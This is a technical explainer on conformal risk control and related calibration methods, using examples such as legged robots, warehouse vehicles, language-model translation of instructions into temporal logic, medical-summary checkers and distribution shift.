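The 95% quantile is the smallest damage level that at least 95% of trips don't exceed. It makes vehicle B look harmless because it doesn't depend on how bad the remaining trips are. Conditional value at risk does account for them, because it is the mean of the worst cases.

*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) gives upper bounds on all these measures from a sample of losses. One way to get such bounds is to put a confidence limit on the whole distribution of losses, but *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that this tends to overestimate the risk. A later method corrects the estimate of each risk measure directly and gives tighter bounds.

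The overestimate can be large. With 999 trips and 95% confidence, the simplest limit on the distribution must allow for maximum damage on 3.9% of trips, even if none of the observed trips had any damage. The bound on the mean of the worst 5% is then 0.039/0.05, or about 0.77. An exact binomial test of whether a trip causes any damage allows for damage on only 0.3% of trips, which gives a bound of 0.06.

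*Conformal Risk Training* derives its CRC-style guarantee from another formula for the mean of the worst cases. If s is the share of cases in the tail, such as 5%, this mean equals the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / s

For any t fixed in advance, the formula gives the average of a new loss, t + max(L − t, 0)/s. This average is at least the mean of the worst cases. If L is monotone, the new loss is too, and running CRC on it bounds that mean. But the new loss can be larger than L, reaching 20 when t = 0, s = 5% and B = 1. A limit of 0.1 on the mean of the worst 5% then requires at least 199 trips without damage, compared with 9 for the same limit on the overall mean.

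Spectral risk measures generalize this idea by weighting each quantile of the loss, with weights that can't decrease as the losses get worse. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 20 on the worst 5% of losses and zero on the rest gives the mean of that 5%. An operator could also combine the two weightings, so that ordinary damage still counts but severe damage counts for more.

Eom and Ersal (2026), in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, weight each calibration loss by its rank and choose the smallest λ for which

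(w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ + w_max B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max) ≤ α

where w_max is the largest possible weight. For the worst 5% of 999 trips, about 50 trips have a weight of 20. The allowance for the unseen trip is then 20B/1,020, or about 2% of B, compared with 0.1% under ordinary CRC.

The ranks must come from the true distribution of losses, which the operator doesn't know. Eom and Ersal estimate it from separate data and use simulations to check that the results remain valid. Their derivation also requires a continuously distributed loss, so a damage score that is exactly zero on most trips doesn't qualify. They apply the method to errors in predicting where obstacles will be at each planning step, and a further argument connects those errors to the vehicle's safety constraint. The guarantee therefore applies to single steps, so a claim about whole trips would need another calculation.

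*Spectral Conformal Risk Control* tests each setting by simulation. It sorts the calibration losses, adds the maximum loss to the list, and averages them thousands of times with random weights that favor the worst losses. It accepts the setting if it can show that at least 95% of such averages would be within the limit. The proofs assume draws from an ideal distribution, which the software only approximates. The method can also check groups separately, but it must divide its allowance for simulation error among every combination of setting, group and limit.

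For a collision indicator, none of these tail methods is necessary. If at most 5% of trips end in a collision, the mean of the worst 5% is 20 times the collision rate. An operator who wants to keep that mean below 2% can run ordinary CRC or LTT with α = 0.1%.

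## What happened when systems were calibrated on their own outcomes?

Researchers have begun to calibrate complete systems on their own outcomes, so far mostly in simulation and with losses that measure bad decisions rather than injuries. The measured risk usually stayed within its limit. The systems differed much more in how much useful work they still did and in how closely the loss tracked physical harm.

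### Damaged robots choosing a route

*What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* calibrates directly on system outcomes, using two simulated legged robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1. Each robot has up to three weakened joints, extra weight and reduced grip. On each mission, its planner can choose a direct route with three hazardous stretches, a mixed route with one, or a long detour over easy ground, or it can decline the mission.

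Each robot is one calibration case, and its loss is the fraction of missions on which the planner picks an infeasible route. Declined missions count as zero loss. The researchers fitted their models on 200 robots, calibrated a decision margin on another 100 with conformal risk control (CRC), and tested on 100 more. They averaged the results over 20 splits of the fitting and calibration robots. A larger margin can make the planner switch routes, so they used the monotone envelope of each robot's loss.

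They compared planners that get different information from the learned model. A decision policy scores the three routes and declining, and the margin can only turn its favorite route into a refusal. A route model predicts whether the robot can complete each route and how long it would take, so a stricter margin may rule out the mixed route and leave the detour. A terrain model does the same by predicting success on each kind of ground and multiplying along the route. At a 5% target, the results as percentages of all missions were:

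| Robot and planner | Infeasible route chosen | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Go2, decision policy | 3.5 | 31.8 |
| Go2, route model | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Go2, terrain model | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| H1, decision policy | 4.5 | 56.6 |
| H1, route model | 4.5 | 34.9 |
| H1, terrain model | 4.1 | 36.4 |

Every average is below 5%, but a robot that declined every mission would also achieve that. The planners differ in the second column. With no risk target, they had declined similar shares of missions (4–5% on Go2 and 13–16% on H1), so the gap comes from how they respond to the margin. The policy can only stop, whereas the other two can take a safer route.

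Training the policy with a penalty for infeasible routes closed much of the gap. The best penalty cut the share of missions it declined to 8.2% on Go2 and 40.8% on H1. But the best penalty changed with the risk target, so a new target could require a differently trained policy, while the other planners needed only a new margin.

At a 2% target, the H1 planners declined between 60% and 82% of missions, partly because the calibration set was small. With 100 robots, CRC reserves 1/101 of the maximum loss for the unseen robot, which is about half of the 2% target. The measured rates of infeasible choices at that target were between 0.5% and 1.2%.

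The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so individual splits can exceed the 5% target. Some H1 splits did, by up to 0.7 percentage points for the terrain model and 0.8 for the policy. The loss is also averaged over all missions, including those H1 declined. Among the missions H1 attempted, about 6% were infeasible with the terrain model and 10% with the policy.

An infeasible choice is only a proxy for a fall. The benchmark has two recorded runs for each stretch of ground and starting position, and it labels a route feasible if both runs succeeded on every stretch. Suppose a robot has a 95% chance of crossing each of the detour's six stretches. There is then a 54% chance that all twelve recorded runs succeed and the route is labeled feasible, even though the robot would fail to complete it about 26% of the time. The planner's choices are calibrated end to end, but the benchmark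 assembles each route's outcome from runs on separate stretches, so a robot that leaves the stairs off balance doesn't start the next stretch off balance.

This study would be hard to repeat on real robots because it used 145,920 simulated runs for Go2 and 109,072 for H1. In a separate comparison, each damaged robot fell 16 to 18 times when tested four times on every hazard.

### Controllers built from written instructions

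*NL2RCtrl* calibrates how a system interprets an instruction before a vehicle acts on it. A user writes a requirement in ordinary language, such as "never enter the purple region". A language model translates it ten times into linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen over time. The system groups translations with the same meaning, ranks the groups by size, and combines the top k into one requirement. An algorithm then builds a controller that satisfies the combined requirement, or the system abstains.

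The setting λ is the number k. A larger k is more cautious because the controller must satisfy more readings of the instruction at once. The loss is 1 if the system issues a controller and the combined requirement does not guarantee the intended one, and 0 otherwise.

CRC requires that this loss never rise as k increases. Half of the argument that it doesn't rise is logical. If the top three readings together guarantee what the user meant, adding a fourth can't undo that, because it only rules out more behavior.

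The other half concerns abstention. A stricter requirement is never easier to satisfy, but the algorithm might run out of time at k = 2 and finish at k = 3. The system would then abstain at k = 2, with a loss of 0, and could issue a wrong controller at k = 3, with a loss of 1. An absorbing abstention rule prevents this. Once the algorithm fails at some k, the system abstains at every larger k, even if it could have built a controller there. As k grows, "issued" can therefore change only from yes to no, and so can "wrong". The loss is 1 only when both are yes, so it never rises.

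This is a neater solution than the envelope because the system's design makes the loss monotone, so it doesn't have to be replaced with a larger one. It would only partly work for the warehouse vehicle. The operator could make the vehicle decline at every margin larger than the smallest one at which it declines. But if the vehicle drives at both 0.4 m and 0.6 m, it can still take a worse aisle at the larger margin, and no logical rule excludes that.

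The researchers calibrated on 300 specifications and tested on 826. They treated each specification as one case and averaged the loss over its phrasings, because most specifications had several.

| Risk level α | Measured risk | Controllers issued |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 13.49% | 84.55% |
| 20% | 16.40% | 86.33% |
| 25% | 22.89% | 89.54% |

Without calibration, a single translation gave a risk of 22.68% and issued controllers for 88.54% of requirements. Calibrating at α = 15% cut the risk by about two fifths and lowered the share of requirements that received controllers by only four percentage points.

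Lowering α from 15% to 10% took the system from issuing most controllers to issuing none. With 300 cases, the average calibration loss had to be at most 9.7%, and no value of k met that limit. Even with all ten translations combined, about 18% of the requirements ended up with a combination that contradicted itself or failed to imply the intended meaning. Combining translations doesn't correct a misunderstanding they share. Calibration can pick the best of the available settings, but it can't supply a safer one.

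The loss here counts violated instructions. It slightly overcounts them, because a controller built from a misread instruction may still happen to do the right thing. A counted failure usually means the vehicle visits the wrong region, or the right regions in the wrong order. The method handles collisions separately, by adding obstacle avoidance to every requirement and relying on the vehicle model to make it hold.

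### Adjusting the setting while the system runs

CRC and learn then test (LTT) choose a setting before deployment. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, instead adjust it after every decision. Their conformal controller observes the loss ℓₜ at step t and sets

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where η is a step size. (In the original, a larger λ is mostly more aggressive, so the sign is reversed.) With α = 1% and η = 0.1 m, a collision would widen the warehouse vehicle's margin by 9.9 cm, and each safe trip would narrow it by 0.1 cm.

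The guarantee needs a safe level λ_safe. If the margin stays at or above this level for K trips in a row, the average loss over those trips must be at most α, whatever happens around the vehicle. If the starting margin λ₁ is no more than η above the safe level's opposite side, that is, no larger than λ_safe + η, the average loss over the first t trips is at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K) / t

for every t from K onwards. The proof adds up the updates. Their sum shows that the average loss equals α + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₁)/(ηt), so the average can be well above α only if the margin has grown a lot. But the margin can't grow past λ_safe + Kη. To get there, it would have to spend K trips above the safe level, and over those trips the average loss is at most α, so the updates can't have raised it.

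If the vehicle starts at 0.5 m and is certain not to collide at 1 m or more, then K = 1, the second term is 6/t, and the first 1,000 trips include at most 16 collisions. The argument does not require exchangeable trips or a monotone loss.

The bound describes an average over trips already made and gives no probability for the next one. The rule also keeps narrowing the margin as long as nothing goes wrong, so 500 safe trips in a row would reduce a 0.5 m margin to zero. This is a reasonable way to tune a system whose losses are frequent and mild, but when the loss is a collision with a person, the rule finds the limit of safety by narrowing the margin until a collision occurs.

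Lekeufack and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated robot crossing a crowded junction, using pedestrian paths from a real video. λ sets how strongly the planner avoids predicted pedestrian positions. The loss is based on the distance to the nearest person, which the controller is meant to keep at an average of at least 2 m. The main comparison was a planner that calibrates prediction sets online for the pedestrians' future positions and steers around those sets.

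| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Calibrated prediction sets, fastest run | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 0.79 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller, η = 100 | 17.4 s | 3.8 m | 1.14 m | No |
| Conformal controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
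| Always very cautious | Never arrives | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

The controller reached the goal about 29% faster than the planner with prediction sets. When the predictor misjudged a pedestrian far from the robot's path, the prediction sets grew anyway and often left the robot nowhere to go. The same error didn't affect the controller, which reacts only to how close people actually come. Standing still didn't guarantee safety, because pedestrians sometimes walked into the stationary robot.

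The table also shows that the loss is a weak measure of harm, because averaging over the whole crossing hides the moment of a collision. Every run in the table kept an average distance above 2 m, including the three that ended in a collision. The robot that ignored people did better on this measure than the two controller runs without a collision.

This is only weak evidence for comparing the two methods, because it covers one scene with one start and one goal. The methods also had different targets, 99% coverage for the prediction sets and an average distance of 2 m for the controller, so their speeds weren't compared at equal risk.

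Two other simulations used losses closer to what the user cares about. In one, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt whose speed the controller set, and the loss was the fraction of failed grasps. Over 1,000 runs, the controller kept the average failure rate within its 5% limit and did as well as a fixed speed chosen with full knowledge of the failure rates. In the other, a trading program had to keep its annual losses within 25%. The controller used the full 25%. As in the crowd example, a version that calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage was more cautious than it needed to be. It stayed far below the limit and gave up potential gains when its forecasts were good.

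### Dividing a risk budget among stages

Some methods fall between the two routes, keeping a separate setting for each stage but calibrating the settings with the other stages in place.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) calibrate three settings of an object detector in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. A confidence threshold determines which detections to keep, a margin enlarges each remaining box, and a third setting determines how many possible labels to attach. The threshold affects the other two settings because the margin, for example, has to suit the boxes that remain.

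The usual CRC proof fails if an engineer calibrates the threshold and then reuses the same images to calibrate the margin, because the threshold depends on those images but not on the next one. Andéol and colleagues avoid this problem by computing two thresholds. For the cautious one, they assume the maximum loss on the unseen image, as in ordinary CRC, and for the optimistic one, they assume zero loss. The threshold that would be chosen after seeing all n + 1 images, including the unseen one, must lie between them. They calibrate the margin and the labels with the optimistic threshold, which makes those settings more cautious, and then run the detector with the cautious threshold, which can only reduce the losses further.

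To limit box errors and label errors together, the engineer divides the error budget between them. The larger of two non-negative losses is never more than their sum, so limits of 0.05 on each give a limit of 0.10 on the larger. The threshold has its own limit of 0.02, which would have to be added only if the joint claim also covered missing detections. The split can be unequal, but the engineer has to choose it before seeing the calibration data.

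Calibration used 2,500 everyday photographs, and testing used another 2,500. For one detector, the measured joint risk was between 0.083 and 0.100, depending on the choice of losses and prediction sets. If box errors and label errors had always occurred together and in equal amounts, the joint risk would have been about 0.05. The two kinds of error therefore occurred mostly on different images, which made the sum of their risks a fairly tight bound on the joint risk here.

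All of these losses concern boxes and labels, not collisions.

*Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) studies search systems that first retrieve a set of candidate documents and then rank them. It sets a limit on the loss at each stage. The first loss is the share of relevant documents that the search fails to retrieve. The second measures errors in the final list, giving more weight to the most relevant documents. A document missed in the first stage is also missing from the final list, so the second loss already includes the first stage's mistakes. A user who cares only about the final list can therefore rely on the second limit alone, without adding the two limits together.

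With both limits at 0.10, the researchers' version of CRC gave a measured risk of 0.007 for the first stage and 0.098 for the final list on one of two datasets. They had chosen the pair of settings that gave the shortest final list, and that pair retrieved nearly everything relevant and left almost all the errors to the ranking stage. When a more constrained version used up the first stage's allowance too, the average final list grew from 68 documents to 77. An engineer dividing the allowed risk between the stages in advance would probably not have guessed that the first stage should get so little of it.

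The CRC version has a finite-sample guarantee for the first stage only. For the second stage, it is guaranteed to meet its loss limit only as the number of calibration cases grows without bound. With a limit of 0.20, its measured loss was 0.2006 on one dataset and 0.2014 on the other. The LTT version, which does have a finite-sample guarantee, had a measured loss of about 0.17.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens if one stage is left out of the calibration. Its system checks medical summaries written by a language model. It flags statements that the patient's records don't support, and it points out sentences in the records that the summary should have included. To be pointed out, a sentence must pass two thresholds, one for looking important and one for looking missing from the summary.

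LTT calibrates both thresholds together over a grid of 441 pairs, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.05. The loss is the fraction of genuine omissions that the system fails to point out. Over 100 random splits of five datasets, the average loss was between 2.0% and 10.4%. For unsupported statements, CRC controls a loss that is 1 if a summary contains even one that the system didn't flag. This loss averaged between 5.7% and 12.8%, also against a 15% limit. The two guarantees are separate, and neither covers a summary that has both problems.

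Adding a second, uncalibrated threshold to the calibrated importance threshold raised the omission loss to between 18.8% and 49.8%, above the limit on every dataset. The importance threshold performed as calibrated, but the second threshold removed sentences that the first had correctly kept.

They also tried the modular remedy, which gives each threshold half of α and half of δ. This was valid, but usually meant more reading for the clinician:

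| Dataset | Thresholds calibrated together | Budget divided in half |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 29.3% | 64.7% |
| Hospital stays | 62.0% | 67.7% |
| Chest X-ray reports | 26.4% | 15.4% |
| Discharge records | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| Biomedical articles | 72.2% | 75.1% |

The figures are the share of source sentences that the system flagged for the clinician to review. Joint calibration did better on four of the five datasets, by a factor of two on the conversations. It did worse on the X-ray reports, probably because of its fixed-sequence testing, which Bedi and colleagues found hurt performance most on short documents. Joint calibration is therefore not automatically tighter, because searching over settings itself loosens the result.

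CARE's losses are distant proxies for patient harm. OpenAI's GPT-5 labels which omissions count, using an existing human summary as a guide. When two clinicians relabelled 15 of the conversations, the omission loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. The system also leaves corrections to the clinician, and nobody has calibrated that last stage. In a small trial with 75 reviews, the share of omissions that reached the clinician's attention rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, counting the system's flags. But clinicians edited flagged and unflagged unsupported statements at similar rates, so a guarantee on flags may not reduce the errors left in the final record.

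### A perception guarantee for any safe planner

The strongest result for the modular route is *Perceive With Confidence*, the study by Dixit and colleagues of a robot walking among chairs. Unlike the studies so far, it ends with a bound on physical collisions, and it gets there by calibrating only the detector:

1. In each of about 400 simulated rooms, run the detector from many sampled viewpoints. Find the smallest enlargement that makes the detected boxes cover the real obstacles from all of them. This gives one number per room.
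2. Choose a threshold from these numbers so that, with 99% confidence, at least 85% of new rooms need no larger enlargement.
3. As the robot moves, combine its views. Treat a place as occupied only if every view so far has marked it as occupied.
4. Use a planner that never enters a place unless it can stay within space known to be free.

If a new room needs no more than the chosen enlargement, every view covers the real obstacles, so the area common to all the views covers them too. Any space that the map marks as free is then free, and the planner doesn't hit anything. Collisions can occur only in the other rooms, which make up at most 15% of the total.

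The planner enters this argument only in the fourth step. A different planner would take the robot to different places, but the enlargement already works from all the sampled viewpoints, so it doesn't matter which ones the robot visits. This is how the method handles closed-loop distribution shift. With the large margin, the enlarged boxes block much of the room at first, but combining each new view with the earlier ones removes some of the excess. On hardware, the robot's paths were about as long as those with a margin of 0.02 m.

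In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions, although it reached its goal slightly less often than the robots with uncalibrated detectors. Zero collisions in 100 rooms suggests a true rate in simulation below about 3%, well under the 15% limit. On hardware, 3 of 30 rooms were unsafe, which is consistent with the limit but doesn't confirm it, because the true rate could be as high as 24%.

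The method assumes that obstacles stay still, that the robot knows its own position, and that the sampled viewpoints represent every place the robot might go. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) takes the same approach with ellipsoids instead of boxes. It enlarges each ellipsoid until it covers the obstacle's true shape, then passes the enlarged ellipsoids to a controller designed to stay safe while always having a permitted move.

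### Reuse or a tighter margin

An operator who replaces the planner can keep Dixit and colleagues' calibration if the new planner also meets the fourth condition. On the direct route, a new planner changes the loss of every trip at every margin, so the operator has to drive or simulate the calibration trips again. The modular route is also easier when the detector is replaced, because engineers can run the new detector on stored images from the same rooms and viewpoints without moving a robot.

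This flexibility makes the modular margin conservative in two ways. The margin has to work from the worst sampled viewpoint in a room, even if the planner in use would never go there. It also treats every missed obstacle as a collision, although at 0.02 m only half of the hardware trials with a missed obstacle ended in a collision.

Calibrating directly on collisions would also have needed fewer rooms. If the 30 hardware trials at 0.73 m had been the calibration set, with stopping as the fallback, CRC's inequality would have given (3 + 1)/31, or about 13%, so those trials alone would have supported an average collision limit of 15%. This guarantee is weaker than that of Dixit and colleagues, which holds with 99% confidence over calibration sets. To match it at a margin fixed in advance, the exact binomial test would need 64 rooms with at most 3 failures. Both 30 and 64 are well below 400,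 but a real robot would have to cross these rooms, and the result would hold for only one planner.

It is unknown how much smaller the margin could have been. Perhaps 0.3 m would have been enough, but Dixit and colleagues did not compare their method with a margin calibrated on collisions. They compared it with an uncalibrated detector, a retrained one, and one calibrated on average errors.

None of these studies calibrates both routes to the same limit on the same physical hazard. Lekeufack and colleagues come closest, but their two planners had different targets. Bedi and colleagues hold the loss and the limit fixed, but their loss measures sentences rather than a physical hazard. A proper test could use Dixit and colleagues' robot and chairs. One margin would come from the worst viewpoint in each room and the other from recorded collisions. Both would use a 15% limit and the same confidence.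 The researchers would then count collisions and completed trips in new rooms, change the planner, and count again without recalibrating.

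## Does the bound hold once the system is deployed?

Conformal risk control (CRC) needs each calibration trip's loss at every candidate margin, but a trip driven with a 0.4 m margin doesn't show what would have happened with 0.6 m. Image calibration doesn't have this problem, because an engineer can apply any threshold to a stored image. For a whole system, the operator has to obtain the missing losses separately, and the usual shortcuts add assumptions to the guarantee.

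### Losses at settings never run

The easiest option is to replay a log. The operator keeps the recorded movements of people and forklifts, reruns the planner at 0.6 m, and checks whether the vehicle's new path crosses anyone else's. The recorded people can't react to the new path, though. Suppose a worker waited for the vehicle to pass. At 0.6 m the vehicle would have stopped further back, and the worker might have stepped out in front of it. In the replay the worker still waits, so the operator misses a possible collision.

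Replays can also produce collisions that wouldn't happen in deployment. In Lekeufack and colleagues' crowd experiment, pedestrians walked into the stationary robot because they were following recorded paths and couldn't step around it.

A simulator can include people who react, and it can repeat the same trip at every margin. Kimiaei, Khalili-Amirabadi and Jalaeian-Farimani (2026), in *Risk-Constrained MPPI Tuning with Update-Aware MA-ES Racing*, tune a robot's path planner this way. They run competing settings on the same simulated trips, with the same obstacles and disturbances, so that no setting gets easier trips than another.

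When CRC is calibrated on simulated trips, its bound holds for simulated trips. If the real collision rate at the chosen margin is higher than the simulated rate by Δ, the bound for real trips is α + Δ, and more simulated trips don't reduce Δ. The robot that Dixit and colleagues calibrated in simulation did worse on hardware, with 3 unsafe trials in 30 against none in 100 simulated rooms. If the two failure rates were equal, there would be about a 1% chance of all three failures falling among the hardware trials. With a 1% limit, a gap of 10 percentage points would raise the bound to 11%.

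The remaining option is to drive fresh trips at each margin and use learn then test (LTT), which needs no assumption about how people would have reacted. But testing 64 margins would take 19,136 trips, because each margin needs at least 299 for a 1% limit.

Kimiaei and colleagues shorten the final test by separating it from the search. They choose one controller, freeze all its settings, and test it once on trips that weren't used to choose it. Their final test is also simulated, but a warehouse operator could choose the margin in simulation and then test only that margin on the real floor. This test would take 299 trips if none ended in a collision. A poor simulator might lead the operator to choose a margin that fails the test, but it can't make the test invalid.

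A good controller can also fail the test. Kimiaei and colleagues set a 15% limit on the failure rate and tested each controller in 32 final trials, so a controller could fail at most one trial and still pass. Of 33 controllers tuned with a standard search method, only 19 passed, although the 33 together failed in 4.6% of their trials.

### When the setting changes the data

Changing the margin also changes the situations the vehicle meets. Suppose that with a 0.8 m margin it avoids the direct aisle, and only 2% of its trips cross the busy loading area. With a 0.4 m margin it can use the direct aisle, and 30% of its trips cross the loading area. If at 0.4 m it collides on 3% of loading-area trips and 0.1% of other trips, its true collision rate is about 0.97%. An operator who knew both collision rates but took the mix of trips from the 0.8 m logs would calculate 0.16%.

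This error goes away if each case is a whole trip driven at the tested margin. If the vehicle drives 1,000 trips at 0.4 m, about 300 of them cross the loading area, because the margin affects which route the vehicle takes. The outcome of each trip also includes how people react during it.

Changes that take longer than a trip remain a problem. Workers may keep their distance from a new vehicle for two weeks, then learn that it always stops and begin to walk in front of it. The operator may calibrate with one vehicle and deploy twenty, which get in each other's way. Winter brings wet floors and poor light. Another warehouse has different aisles and workers with different habits, and a thousand trips in one building are still a sample of only one building. To make a claim about new warehouses in general, the operator has to count each warehouse as one case.

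Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, deal with populations that react to the setting. Their main example is a bank whose lending rules change how its customers behave. They write D(λ) for the population that results from using setting λ, and aim to control the expected loss at λ over D(λ). Their procedure starts at a safe setting and relaxes it in steps, collecting new data after each one. From the current setting λ_old, it moves to the smallest λ for which

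R̂(λ) + c + τ(λ_old − λ) ≤ α

where R̂(λ) is the average loss at λ on data collected under λ_old, c allows for sampling error, and τ allows for the population's reaction.

For the vehicle, suppose α is 1%, the average loss at the new margin is 0.1%, c is 0.3%, and τ is 2 percentage points per metre. The operator can then narrow the margin by 0.3 m before collecting new trips. With high probability, every setting used along the way has risk at most α.

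This guarantee depends on τ being larger than the true rate at which the distribution of losses shifts as λ changes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is usually unknown and suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the problem. Their method also requires a monotone loss. In addition, it uses R̂(λ), the average loss at a setting that nobody has used yet. A bank with records of who repaid can calculate this average for a new threshold, but the warehouse operator must again rely on replays or simulation.

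### A known shift

Sometimes the operator knows how deployment will differ from calibration. Let w(x) be the probability of a trip of type x in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. For a next trip of type x, the weighted version of CRC by Angelopoulos and colleagues picks the smallest λ for which

(w(X₁)L₁(λ) + … + w(Xₙ)Lₙ(λ) + w(x)B) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)) ≤ α

With equal weights, this is ordinary CRC.

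Suppose calibration trips have a 10% chance of crossing the loading area, but half of all trips will cross it after deployment. A loading-area trip has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and any other trip has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If 99 of the 999 calibration trips crossed the loading area and the next trip will too, the weights add up to 1,000. A 1% limit allows a total weighted loss of 10, with 5 reserved for the unseen trip. The operator can accept a margin with either one collision in the loading area and none elsewhere, or nine elsewhere and none in the loading area. Ordinary CRC would accept nine collisions anywhere.

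Given CRC's other conditions, the bound on the expected loss is exactly α, provided that the mix of trips changes but the chance of a collision on each type of trip stays the same. A new mix of routes could meet this condition, but workers becoming bolder would not. Every type of trip that occurs in deployment must also have been possible in calibration. If the operator never ran the vehicle at night during calibration, no weighting can make up for the missing night trips.

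The weights must also be correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating them by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs, but they leave the effect of estimation errors to future work. Aldirawi and colleagues extend weighting to losses that aren't monotone, but their finite-sample guarantee also assumes known weights.

Even correct weights make the data less informative. A collision in the loading area now counts as a loss of 5, so a bound based on the largest possible loss becomes about five times as loose. Compensating takes about 25 times as many trips. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* instead uses the sum of the squared weights. In this example, that sum is about 2,750 rather than 999, which would make the method's safety allowance roughly 1.7 times as large.

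### An unknown shift

If the operator can't describe the shift, a bound on its size may still help. The total variation distance (TV) between two populations is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that ordinary CRC has an expected loss of at most

α + B × (TV₁ + … + TVₙ)

where TVᵢ is the distance between the distributions of calibration trip i and the next trip. Suppose each of 999 calibration trips differs from the next by only 0.1%. The distances add up to 99.9%, so with α = 1% the bound is 100.9%. This is useless, since the collision rate can't exceed 100% anyway. Collecting more trips makes it worse.

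The problem lies in the bound, not in CRC itself. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, replace the sum with a weighted average. For non-negative losses, their bound is

α + B × (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes when trip i and the next trip swap places. The operator fixes weights between 0 and 1 in advance. If all the weights are 1, the method is ordinary CRC. If the trips are independent, dᵢ is at most twice TVᵢ, so the bound in the example is about 1.2%.

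The bound is tighter still when all the calibration trips come from one population. These trips determine the margin, so the shift affects only the next trip. A change of 0.1% in that trip's distribution can raise its expected loss by at most 0.1% of B, so the bound is 1.1%.

Small shifts therefore matter less than the summed bound implies, but shifts in practice may not be small. If 20% of winter trips are on wet floors and none of the calibration trips were, the distance between the two distributions is at least 20%, and the bound on the collision rate is at least 21%. The true rate may be much lower, because the bound allows for a collision on every wet-floor trip, but the operator can only show this by running test trips on wet floors.

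Giving recent trips more weight can help with gradual drift. Farinhas and colleagues use weights that shrink by 1% for each trip further back. With 999 trips and a population that drifts by 0.001% per trip, these weights reduce the excess over α from 1 percentage point to 0.2. However, the weights add up to only about 99, so the allowance for the unseen trip is just over 1% of B. With a 1% target, the vehicle would stay parked even after 999 trips without a loss.

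*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies a related method to AI agents that search for information and use software tools, treating an agent's whole run as one case. Its excess term multiplies the distance between the weighted calibration runs and current runs by a limit on how fast the risk can change with that distance. According to the paper, no method can certify the same risk level after a drift without an assumption linking the old and new distributions. It therefore presents the result as something to report and audit, not as a certificate.

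### Conformal policy control

A shift caused by the system's own choices is easier to handle, because the operator can calculate how those choices will change. Prinster and colleagues use this calculation in conformal policy control. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action. The method starts with a safe policy, whose risk is already acceptable, and an optimized policy, which performs better but may be dangerous. It uses losses recorded under the safe policy to decide how far to move towards the optimized one.

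For the warehouse, let the action be the choice of margin for a whole trip. The new policy gives each margin a probability proportional to

min(optimized probability, β × safe probability)

The number β caps the likelihood ratio, which is the optimized probability divided by the safe one. A very small β reproduces the safe policy and a very large β the optimized one. With β = 2, the probabilities could be:

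| Margin | Safe policy | Optimized policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.6 m | 9% | 30% | 45% |
| 0.4 m | 1% | 50% | 5% |

To calibrate β, the operator weights each recorded trip by the new probability of its margin divided by the old probability. Trips at 0.8 m get a weight of 0.56 and the others get 5. The operator then raises β in steps, checks an inequality like the one for weighted CRC at each step, and keeps the last value before the first failure, as in generalized CRC. Suppose 1,000 recorded trips are split among the margins exactly as in the safe policy. With α = 1%, β = 2 passes if there was only one collision at the two smaller margins and none at 0.8 m, provided every smaller β passes too.

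This calculation requires each trip's loss only at the margin used on that trip, so the operator doesn't have to guess what would have happened at the others. But the safe policy must sometimes use the smaller margins, because if it always used 0.8 m, there would be no data on 0.4 m to reweight.

The system can follow the new policy by rejection sampling. It draws a margin from the optimized policy and computes β times the margin's probability under the safe policy, divided by its probability under the optimized policy. It accepts the margin with that probability, capped at 1, and draws again if it rejects it. Here it always accepts 0.8 m, accepts 0.6 m 60% of the time, and accepts 0.4 m 4% of the time. Rejection sampling is especially useful when there are too many possible actions to list, as with sentences or protein sequences.

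The expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced. If that change is 1%, a 1% target becomes a bound of about 2%. Generalized CRC required a loss that changes smoothly with the setting, which excluded collisions. Here only the policy has to change smoothly with β, and the cap ensures that it does.

Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments. The medical question-answering test described earlier used generalized CRC, and the other two used policy control. In one of these two, a model chose which examples to learn from in three datasets on robot arms, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. The researchers marked some examples as ones to avoid and set a 20% limit on choosing them. Policy control kept the choices within this limit while the model's prediction error fell, and in some cases the error was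 lower than without the limit.

In the last experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of a protein-design problem. Without control, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. Policy control kept the share near the chosen limit while the sequences improved. With limits somewhat above 60%, the sequences were slightly better than without control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid ones.

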